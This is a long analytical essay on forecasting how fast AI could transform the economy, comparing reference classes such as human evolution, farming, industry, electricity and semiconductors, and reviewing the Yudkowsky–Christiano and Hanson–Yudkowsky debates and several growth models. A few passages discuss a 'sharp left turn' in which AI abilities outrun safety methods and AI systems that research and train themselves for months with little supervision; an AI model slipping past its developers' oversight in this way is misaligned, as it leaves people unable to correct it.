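The growth in brain size is still useful evidence, because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking brought no benefit, individuals with smaller brains would do better and brains would shrink. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the extra food it required. This may have stopped being true quite recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now.

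A sceptic could answer that intelligence did become harder to improve, but that selection for it grew stronger and made up the difference. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably grew stronger, as people competed more and more by outwitting each other. But there is a limit to how much this can explain. If a mutation gives its carriers a proportion s more offspring, in a population of N, then

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

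generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, which would take 875 generations, or about 20,000 years. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and spreading would take about two million years. If improvements to the brain had become this much less valuable, human evolution would almost have stopped.

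This calculation is about how many children people had, which is only loosely related to how well they could think. If people chose the partner who seemed cleverest, being slightly more intelligent could have led to having many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the argument, because an AI working out how proteins fold doesn't get such a large benefit from being slightly better than its rivals.

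He also argues that if intelligence had become much harder to evolve, other species should have had time to catch up. Many species have evolved good poisons without any one far outdoing the rest, but chimpanzees have not evolved even a simple language. However, I find no comparable gap between *Homo sapiens* and its closest relatives.

 Neanderthals made complex tools and survived until about 40,000 years ago, so near competitors did exist for a long time.

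Yudkowsky argues that natural selection improved human brains at a rate that did not depend much on how clever people already were, whereas an AI that did its own research would speed up as it improved, like the engineers who run on the chips they design. He therefore expects an AI either to get stuck or to improve very fast, with little in between. He also expects the last stretch before human level to be short, because people and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture. If engineers needed 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*.

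### What evolution selected for

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) answers that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured technology in them. A chimpanzee has to find food and get along with other chimpanzees, and science would not help it do either. Quite simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at building things or passing on knowledge, but selection cannot favour a skill for the benefits it will bring to distant descendants. Teaching also benefits the group more than the teacher. These skills improved quickly once they began to affect how many children people had. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so they should adopt each improvement as it becomes available.

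*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the rapid rise of humans to the sales of a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have had a sales department from the start.

Yudkowsky replies that the leap is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours could also design nuclear power stations, and this took only a limited number of new genes. He infers that some small change must open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers could come across it too. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he doubts that a system with 95% of the right ideas will have even 10% of the effect, since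 no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin, and chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Both could be right about evolution. A small change may bring new abilities in many fields, and developers may still approach it gradually if weaker versions are worth selling. Language models have so far developed much as Christiano's argument would suggest, with several years of useful but unreliable products between the first fluent models and the ones that proved famous conjectures. Models also acquired their skills in a different order from our ancestors. Language came late in human evolution, whereas models could write fluently before they could do arithmetic reliably. No stage of AI closely matches a chimpanzee, so it is hard to say when the short last stretch would begin. Yudkowsky already considered language models shallow in 2021, and their steady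 progress does not rule out a later jump from a different design.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two questions. Would simple changes make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue all the simple changes that would make AI much more powerful? Ngo puts the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. If Christiano's reply requires both, and the answers are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the numbers are rough and the argument covers a small part of what matters. The second question also seems too strict, because developers can miss some improvements and still make fairly steady progress, as long as they don't miss a very important one for long.

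Ngo considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture. The most likely, to which he gives a 45% probability, is that natural selection did not favour culture directly. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. Yet animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives.

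The next explanation, at 40%, is that culture is not very useful until a species has other skills, such as copying accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through twenty, and at 99% a hundred. A steady improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable quite suddenly, although this would happen earlier for easy skills than for difficult ones. The last explanation, at 15%, is that culture requires abilities too complex for other animals to evolve. Either of these two explanations would make a jump in AI more likely, even if developers aimed for usefulness throughout.

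As for the second question, researchers can overlook good ideas for a long time too. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, its discovery may have a larger effect. Developers also train models on what they can easily measure and hope that other skills follow. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and could not simply specify every ability they wanted. This makes AI development more like natural selection than Christiano's reply suggests.

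### Brains or culture

People had modern brains for a long time before they had much power. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. In between, the human economy grew extremely slowly. Nobody, however clever, could build a rocket alone, because spaceflight depended on knowledge that people had collected over thousands of generations.

A small improvement in learning could have started this process. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of its parents' knowledge and adds discoveries equal to another 4%. Knowledge then shrinks by 1% a generation, until little remains beyond what people can work out for themselves. If discoveries rise to 6%, knowledge grows by 1% a generation and is about 21,000 times as large after a thousand generations, even though individuals in the two populations might be hard to tell apart.

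Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the cultural explanation to reject the comparison with AI. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with.) An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes more than 1.2 billion in twenty years, and in that time natural selection adjusts the species once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The figure is illustrative, since one adjustment in one brain may be worth much more or less than one round of selection.

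On this account, humans pulled ahead because they found a way to avoid wasting an enormous amount of learning. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training billions of small ones and deleting them. They do train each new model from scratch, but if each uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the latest, so reusing their training perfectly would gain little. A comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that more learning produces more progress in both cases. Culture suddenly increased the amount of usable learning about a billionfold, whereas AI developers can expect only steady gains from larger training runs.

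*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading because animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn from their elders how to crack nuts. But Pope's argument may still hold. If a species forgets as much as it discovers, each generation gets the same head start as the last, and only a growing head start can produce anything like human history.

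A more serious problem is that AI may have a similar bottleneck. A comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also kept improving as it trained. Language models at the time had no comparable way to keep learning. They usually couldn't carry what they worked out in one conversation into the next, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

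That limit has weakened. The proofs of 2026 went well beyond what the models had read, and Codex users can save instructions for later sessions. If AI systems come to build on each other's work as scientists do, they will have something like a culture of their own, and Pope's reasoning would give some support to a forecast of faster progress. Pope thinks AI could cause a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expects a smaller leap than the one from genes to culture, because neither route would suddenly make learning several orders of magnitude faster.

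Yudkowsky had considered a version of the cultural explanation ten years earlier. If people owe their success to crossing a threshold for sharing knowledge, the gain happened once and AI may not repeat it. He thinks people may be only a little way past that threshold, since they share skills slowly through speech, whereas AI systems could copy skills directly. However, the first small amount of sharing may have brought most of the benefit. This can't be settled from the growth record, because nobody has yet seen what perfect sharing would add.

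### What in AI corresponds to evolution

People who use this case often disagree because they match evolution with different parts of AI development.

| Comparison | What the rise of humans corresponds to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution is like one training run | A model begins to learn by itself much faster than its training can teach it | A sudden jump during training or soon afterwards |
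| Evolution is like AI research as a whole | Researchers come across a much more general design | A jump if they have long overlooked it, steadier progress if they select for usefulness throughout |
| AI training is like human culture | Developers have already found a way to keep most of what their systems learn | Fast but fairly steady progress, unless AI speeds up research |

The first comparison, between evolution and training, is weak because genes set up a brain that then has to learn almost everything an adult knows, whereas training puts knowledge and skills directly into the model. Comparing evolution with AI research avoids this problem, since researchers determine how a system will learn, as genes do for a brain. But researchers can plan ahead, and evolution can't. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which engineers build easily but evolution has produced only a handful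 of times, because a partly evolved wheel is no use to an animal.

The comparison with culture describes ordinary training well, but it may become less accurate as AI systems do more by themselves. *A lens on the sharp left turn* discusses a thought experiment by Steven Byrnes in which evolution is replaced by a designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. In this version, the length of time without supervision matters more than the loss of learning at death. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little opportunity to surprise its developers, but a group of AI systems that did research for months and trained on its own results would have much more, even if every model in it began as an ordinary language model.

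### A single case

Humans are the only species on Earth to have developed advanced technology. Anyone who studies how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so we can infer little about how likely it was from the fact that it evolved here.

Yudkowsky draws on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to ask whether luck could explain the rise from apes. If many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks, and each lock usually takes far longer than that, the few who succeed will have spent about an hour on each lock on average, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. Likewise, if intelligent life required several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly through the history of any species that achieved it. With five such steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than seven million years is under 1%, so the change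 from ape to human was probably not one of these unlikely steps.

The rapid rise of humans from apes supports the claim that natural selection could turn apes into humans without extraordinary luck, but it does not show that such a change usually brings a sudden leap in power. Another species might have developed technology through ten million years of slowly improving tools, and we cannot check how typical the human case is because it is the only one we have.

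The speed of human evolution is hard to translate into a forecast for AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the 500 million years since animals diversified in the Cambrian period with the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years from ape to human correspond to about one year of AI progress. Starting from the first primates, perhaps 65 million years ago, gives nearly eight years. A four-year doubling of output might fit into eight years but not into one. The essay calls the comparison forced and concludes that the chimpanzee case should not carry much weight.

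Forecasters also use evolution to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, put the total computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10^41 basic operations. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Because evolution produced intelligence inefficiently, some people treat the larger figure as an upper limit. Luck matters more here than in the argument about apes. If only one planet in a million with animal life produces a technological species, a search that repeated evolution's methods would typically need far more computation than Earth's history suggests. Forecasters use the estimate to predict when human-level AI might become affordable, and someone can accept it without expecting growth to jump when that happens.

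## Can past cases forecast an event without precedent?

Forecasters who prefer different past cases seldom persuade each other, partly because they disagree about what any past case can show. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued over this. ("Foom" means an AI rapidly improving itself.) Hanson thought earlier jumps in economic growth were the best available guide to AI, but Yudkowsky thought AI would differ too much from all of them.

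### Reference class tennis

Hanson preferred the outside view because people do so badly with the inside view. A detailed story about AI has many steps, and if each of ten steps has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has only an 11% chance. In a June 2008 post that Yudkowsky later quoted at length, Hanson instead looked at the few occasions when growth had sped up. Their pattern suggested a new doubling time of a week to a month. He expected people to object that AI was a special case, and noted that enthusiasts had said the same about internet companies in the 1990s. Still, when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

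Yudkowsky answered that the best method depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket before anyone launched it, because they knew the laws that governed each part. A student predicting when she will finish an essay does better to look at how long her past essays took. When the underlying causes change, Yudkowsky trusted neither method and thought a forecaster could only reason loosely about the new causes and predict a direction. For example, he was confident that faster designers would speed up Moore's law, but he would not say by how much.

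Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s. Unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting some inflation. That relationship held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but it shifted once the bank stopped and firms and workers came to expect rising prices. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasters should model the causes that stay the same when policy changes. Yudkowsky applies this to AI, arguing that people with much the same brains produced all the technological progress on record, so the pattern could change if something else did the thinking.

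In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks a class that supports what it already believes. A blogger known as taw had classed an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, taw claimed, had ever come true. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the moment when human designers took over from evolution, and conclude that expecting the future to resemble the past was far too cautious. Whoever turned out to be right could say afterwards that AI had obviously resembled their cases.

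Yudkowsky also denied that research on planning supports Hanson's method. He compared predicting a student's next essay from her earlier ones to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn. Animal brains, farming and industry have much less in common. Trusting the outside view on economies because it works for homework also means comparing two very different things. Yudkowsky seems right. The experiments show that people plan badly, which is a good reason to distrust confident stories about AI, but they do not show that a fifth change can be predicted from four over 600 million years.

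### Tested and untested theories

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's causal stories relied on ideas nobody had tested. New theories are easy to invent, so he thought forecasters should use ones that already work on familiar cases. For example, someone with a theory of how Einstein made great discoveries should first try it on ordinary insights, which are much more common. Hanson took his own ideas from research on economic growth, where hundreds of economists had spent decades comparing models with data. Yudkowsky's central idea, that evolution and human thought are ways of searching for good designs that differ in power, had not been tested like this.

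Hanson compared predictions of an intelligence explosion to the business plans of internet start-ups, which typically projected a slow start and then an enormous surge in sales. New companies can nearly always explain why they will take off, but very few million-dollar investments earn billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did take off, so no general law rules out such growth. Both points are correct. Investors can reconcile them by counting how many of thousands of start-ups took off, but forecasters don't have thousands of economies to count.

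Hanson also denied that he was merely drawing an analogy. He argued that whether two things are similar depends on what one wants to know. A hammer's length and weight help determine how hard it hits, while its colour and texture determine how it would look on a wall, where it may resemble a mask. He thought economics had already found the features relevant to questions about growth.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows which features are relevant. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. A thin ten-foot pin has little of either but would be awkward to carry. People see this at once because they picture someone trying to pack it, which means they are thinking about causes. Even the choice of a reference class therefore depends on an inside view.

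A theory can also fit the past very well and still forecast badly, because other theories fit equally well. Moore's law might describe how chips improve with time, with spending or with the amount of thinking that engineers do. These accounts are hard to tell apart using past data, because time, spending and thinking all increased together. Their forecasts differ only if that relationship changes, for example because engineers think faster.

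Yudkowsky added that in Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers, the machines became cheaper over time but never faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson replied that economists' usual measure of labour already combines the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many programmers cannot do what the original group could do with a hundred times as long. Hanson accepted that a model could treat speed separately.

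Yudkowsky asked whether any theory tested before humans existed could have predicted what human intelligence would do. Hanson made another concession in reply, saying that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. A forecaster who uses only tested ideas may therefore miss the largest changes. But most untested ideas are wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which ones would predict those changes.

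Events since 2008 have not clearly favoured either method. Hanson thought software copies of human brains would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. Developers instead built today's leading systems by training them on huge amounts of data.

### When a comparison counts as a reference class

By 2021, people were calling many different things the outside view. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed some: extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He had heard people call Cotra's model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of those who used the term had a reference class in mind, and he worried that people trusted looser methods because reference class forecasting had done well in experiments. He proposed dropping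 both terms and naming the specific method instead. He argued that much of what people call reference class forecasting is really analogy, which relies on fewer cases and weaker similarities. An analogy can still be useful, but the experiments on homework give no reason to prefer it to a causal argument.

Yudkowsky proposed that a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. This test is sensible, but its result often depends on the question in dispute. Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took over particular kinds of work. AI passes the test if it does the same, but fails if it can replace people in nearly all work.

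Garfinkel defended the broader use of the outside view by pointing to the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people predicted political and economic events. For any such event, for example a coup in Venezuela, forecasters had many possible reference classes and no clear rule for choosing among them. As Garfinkel reads the results, this did not cause much trouble, and people who ignored reference classes often did very badly. An outside view can therefore improve a forecast without being very reliable.

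Forecasting tournaments are good evidence that people can choose reference classes sensibly, though Garfinkel acknowledges that the problem of choosing a class may be much worse elsewhere. Most tournament questions had answers within about a year, so forecasters could learn which kinds of class worked. Nobody has had that kind of practice forecasting transformations of the world economy.

Garfinkel also gives an example of a reference class made up of past arguments rather than past technologies. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had matched computers to insects around 1990, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom dated the same match to the 1970s. If capable people could see insect-level intelligence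 in such different machines, the comparison was probably too vague to support a forecast. Forecasters can use a record of past errors in this way to check one step of a causal argument without predicting the whole outcome.

### Few cases, mostly successes

All the reference classes proposed for AI contain very few cases. Suppose something happened in all three past transitions. An outcome with only a 37% chance each time would still do that about once in twenty tries, so the record is compatible with any chance from about 37% to 100%. If 157 students in a row finished late, the same test would put the chance of finishing late at about 98% or more. Even this calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and economic transitions are not, since industry depended on farming and computers need electricity.

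People also choose past cases in hindsight, from inventions that succeeded. Kishtainy, for example, compares AI with steam, electricity and information technology. Anyone who uses such cases to estimate how long AI will take to raise productivity has already assumed that AI will raise it. The standard definition of a general-purpose technology also selects for successes, because a technology must spread through most of the economy to qualify.

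One way to avoid this is to include every technology that people once expected to be transformative. That would add earlier AI and nuclear power, which the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested in 1954 might make electricity too cheap to meter. For AI, Armstrong and Sotala, who study predictions about it, cite Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that by 2000 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing like a person, and a 2011 forecast that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade. Hanson similarly points out that in each earlier automation boom, people expected cheap substitutes for human brains.

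There is no agreed list of technologies that were expected to transform the economy, but invented numbers can show how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose informed people expected twenty technologies to do so and four did. Each of the four raised annual growth from 3% to 4% for twenty years, which left output 21% larger than it would have been otherwise. The other sixteen had no measurable effect. Suppose also that three of the successes and two of the failures had large sales early on.

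| Reference class | Cases | Share that transformed the economy | Average gain in output after twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous successes | 4 | 100% | 21% |
| Everything once expected to be transformative | 20 | 20% | 4% |
| The same, but only those with large early sales | 5 | 60% | 13% |

Including the failures cuts the forecast by four-fifths, and taking account of early sales restores much of it. AI surely belongs in the last row, since companies already earn billions from it. But early sales are only one of many features a forecaster could use to select cases. Counting only technologies that had missed earlier deadlines, as AI has, might give a much lower figure.

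The share of failures also depends on when one counts. Someone who judged electric motors in 1899, when they still drove very little factory machinery, would have counted them as a failure. Timing also affects taw's class of beliefs in a new world, which has no successes partly because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of the end of the world.

The broader class is also incomplete, because it contains only changes that people expected. It leaves out farming, one of the two largest accelerations in history, because nobody predicted its effects before it began. Finding no explosive growth among twenty technologies would also prove little. If each had a 14% chance of causing it, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did.

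Cases can look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with growth. Language models and the printing press both involve text, but the press's larger effect in ports suggests that what readers could do with knowledge may have mattered more than how cheaply they got it. Hanson chose the members of his class by a result, faster growth, rather than by its cause, so a forecaster would have to know already whether AI will speed up growth to know whether it belongs.

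### Rules for choosing a class

One remedy is to decide which causes matter before looking at the outcomes. A forecaster might ask whether a technology replaces workers in most jobs, whether it speeds up its own improvement, and whether it can spread without new factories or power lines, and then use only past cases with the same answers as AI. This would stop people from choosing a class for its conclusion. But three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and the report's five candidates can cover at most five of them, so there may well be no past case with the same answers as AI. The questions also come from a theory of growth, and anyone choosing them today already knows how electricity and farming turned out.

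Forecasting from past cases is easier when the question is narrower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) combines reference classes with estimates of how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can make. Companies have expanded production of many complicated machines, so forecasts of robot production have far more precedents to draw on than forecasts of the world economy. A forecaster can build a larger forecast from several narrow ones, but needs a causal model to join them.

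Yudkowsky suggests looking for one model that fits all the cases instead of choosing between them. Such a model would have to explain why chips improved exponentially while chess programs gained only a steady amount of playing strength from each doubling of computing power. This approach uses more of the evidence, and a model that failed to fit several cases would be easy to reject. But his objection to Hanson still applies, because models that fit every case may still make different predictions about AI.

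Another option is to give each class a weight and average the forecasts. This stops a single class from deciding the result, but the weights need a justification. Even equal weights depend on how history is divided into classes, so the forecast can change without any new evidence. If electricity, semiconductors and printing suggest gradual change, and growth modes and human evolution suggest a sharp break, gradual change gets three-fifths of the weight. Splitting growth modes into farming and industry reduces that to half. Splitting semiconductors into computers and the internet instead raises it to two-thirds.

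Tetlock's advice is to start with a reference class and then adjust for the details of the case. The stronger the later evidence, the less the starting point matters. Suppose one class gives a 1% chance of explosive growth and another gives 20%, and a forecaster then sees evidence that is ten times as likely to appear when explosive growth is coming as when it is not. The two estimates become 9% and 71%, still far apart. Evidence a thousand times as likely would bring them to 91% and over 99%. But people would still have to agree on how strong the evidence was, which would require the causal arguments that the reference class was supposed to avoid.

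Starting from a reference class works best when the forecaster can soon find out that it was wrong. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gives the example of AI companies' revenue. Software firms' growth usually surges and then levels off a year or two after they find a product that sells, so it was reasonable to assume that AI companies would slow down too. Instead, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%, and Anthropic's then tripled in a single quarter of 2026.

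Growth like that has to slow eventually. At Anthropic's pace in that quarter, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would exceed world output within two years. Forecasters who relied on the software firms were therefore right to expect a slowdown, but wrong about when it would come. They could see the error within months because companies report their sales frequently. World output changes much more slowly, so a forecaster who started from the wrong reference class could go on using it for years.

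## How the choice of class changes the forecast

A forecaster who picks the wrong reference class may be wrong by a little or by a factor of millions, depending on which classes were being considered. The table shows what each class implies if AI follows the same pattern.

| Reference class | Growth | Delay before growth changes | Shape of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 2% a year per person, as now | About 40 years, or nearly 100 from an earlier starting date | None nationally, but a surge of about a decade in factories |
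| Semiconductors | About 2% a year per person, with up to 0.7 points more during a surge | 25 to 45 years | None, beyond a surge of about a decade |
| Printing press | No number for the whole economy | Three centuries or more, if printing caused modern growth at all | None visible |
| Farming and industry as separate modes (Hanson) | Output doubles every 1.3 weeks to 4 years | No reliable date | Sharp if it resembles the arrival of farming, gradual if it resembles industry |
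| Farming and industry as one long acceleration (Roodman) | Rises without limit | Infinite output in 2047, or about 2080 if one starts from actual recent growth | Gradual, then explosive |
| Human evolution | No number | No number | A sudden jump, or steady progress if developers select for usefulness throughout |

The growth rates in the first two rows are measurements, while those in the fourth and fifth are extrapolations. Human evolution gives no growth rate because natural selection did not produce goods and services. To get a number from it, a forecaster has to assume what a far more capable AI would do in the economy.

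The table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the choice of class, because its rows also differ in what they measure. Some cover American income per person and others cover world output since the Stone Age. Two models from 2026 come closer, because each changes the historical comparison and keeps most other assumptions the same.

### One model with two histories

Jones and Tonetti's model divides production into tasks, and firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a worker would have. This leads to the equation

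growth of total factor productivity = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is how fast productivity would grow if machines got better at their tasks no faster than people do at theirs.

In American private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital earned 35% of income. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from output per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over others. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, that accounts for 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points. Subtracting this from 2.3% leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 points a year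 faster than people to produce the growth that occurred.

The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are the reverse. If newly automated tasks instead used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, concentration would explain 1.2 points rather than 2.4, and the machines' lead over people would almost disappear. Nobody has tested the assumption, though Jones and Tonetti say that future work could.

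The rate of automation is the other weak point. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. The tool listed tasks that people could in principle do by hand and that businesses needed both in 1950 and today, then estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

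In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti warned that this step was the "weak link" in their results. They put the machines' lead at 5 or more percentage points a year in that version, then lowered it to 3 or more in March. Such a large change in ten weeks suggests that this historical calibration is a less stable basis for arguments about AI than it sounds.

For forecasting, the model also includes research. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The model's two runs differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The table gives the results from March.

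| | AI continues the pattern of private business | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite by about then, unless people must always do some essential task |

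They revised the paper again in May. Jones's slides from that month show growth reaching 13% in the computer case, a rate that Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. The private business case hardly changed.

Whether growth explodes depends on a single number, which measures how strongly each round of progress feeds the next:

feedback ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / growth of output

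With human improvement of 0.5% a year and output growth of 3%, this comes to about 1 for private business and 2 for computers. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

long-run growth = feedback × population growth / (1 − feedback)

The more exact feedback figure for private business is 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. So even in the slow case growth would accelerate, but this would take far longer than anyone's career. This eventual rate is also extremely sensitive to the feedback figure. A feedback of 0.90 would give 9% and 0.98 would give 49%, and no one can measure automation since 1950 precisely enough to tell these apart.

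Past data are also a poor guide to whether some tasks will always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth in the private business case eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. But for the first 75 years, that path looks the same as one on which machines eventually do every task.

A more immediate problem with the computer case is that its growth starts at 4.2%, already twice the actual American rate. The rest of the economy would have to start progressing like the computer industry at once. Jones and Tonetti call the two cases extremes and expect a mixture. If the change to computer-like progress took twenty years, the date of infinite income would presumably be later too, but neither run shows by how much.

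### Critics who expect faster automation

Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so a better language model counts in the same way as a better tractor, and AI cannot speed up its own improvement specifically. Research in the model also improves machines at every task at once, although firms would gain most from working on whichever task is holding them back. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment rather than births.

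These are reasonable additions, though Coey concedes that proposing them is much easier than building a model that includes them. Some would change the forecast less than they seem to. Firms have always wanted to automate their worst bottlenecks, so the record since 1950 already reflects that incentive. Digital workers would remove the main limit on growth only if they could do the tasks that remain, and many of those are physical.

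Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor disagrees, and expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs growth requires, because robots now mostly need ordinary engineering, computing power and data. Once human labour no longer limits growth, the elasticity matters much less than the speed of automation. The disagreement about growth is therefore largely about how soon robots can do these jobs. The data behind the calibration end between 2017 and 2023, so they are little help in judging whether such a change is coming.

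### The same choice in a climate model

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. In one version AI resembles earlier information technology, and in the other it resembles an industrial revolution. The paper takes its growth paths from the literature, so the model shows what would follow from each version but does not test which is right.

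| | Growth of income per person in 2100 | Warming by 2100 with little climate policy | Best carbon tax in 2100, per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 3.4°C | $356 |
| AI like information technology | 2.1% | 3.5°C | $291 |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 4.2°C | $557 |

Growth is 1.2 times the no-AI rate on the information-technology path and 2.3 times on the industrial path. The choice of class also determines whether AI should lower or raise the carbon tax (last column). On the information-technology path, AI raises yearly emissions in 2100 by almost a quarter, but it also helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings, and this outweighs the extra emissions, so each tonne of carbon does less harm. On the industrial path, the extra emissions outweigh the benefit of adaptation. Ye and colleagues find that if climate policy stayed weak, climate costs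 would cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains on the information-technology path and a quarter on the industrial path. With the best carbon tax, those losses shrink to about 4% and 1%.

Ye and colleagues' growth path is much milder than Hanson's, even though both appeal to the industrial revolution. One reason is that a past acceleration can be projected forward in two ways. If world output grew by 0.08% a year in the farming era and grows by 3% now, industry added 2.9 percentage points to growth, or multiplied it by about 38. If AI adds the same number of points, growth rises to about 6% a year. If AI multiplies growth by the same factor, output grows by more than 110% a year and doubles in less than a year. Ye and colleagues' path is closer to the first calculation, and Hanson uses the second.

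The history of industry doesn't show whether to multiply or add. Multiplying seems natural if growth is self-reinforcing, because the current rate then affects the next one. Adding suits a new source of growth that works alongside the old ones. Two forecasters who both class AI with the Industrial Revolution can therefore produce forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly twenty.

### Averaging the forecasts

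Someone who cannot choose between classes may prefer to weight them. As an example with invented weights, suppose that output will grow at one of three rates for ten years.

| Growth per year | Weight | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 30% | 2.59 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 1,024 | 102.4 |

The median outcome is 1.28 times today's output, and the mean is about 104 times. The fastest class has a tenth of the weight but accounts for more than 98% of the mean. If the forecaster moves five points of weight from the fastest class to the slowest, the mean nearly halves, to about 53, and the median does not change. Few people could say whether they give explosive growth a 10% or a 5% chance, so the mean depends mostly on a weight chosen by feel.

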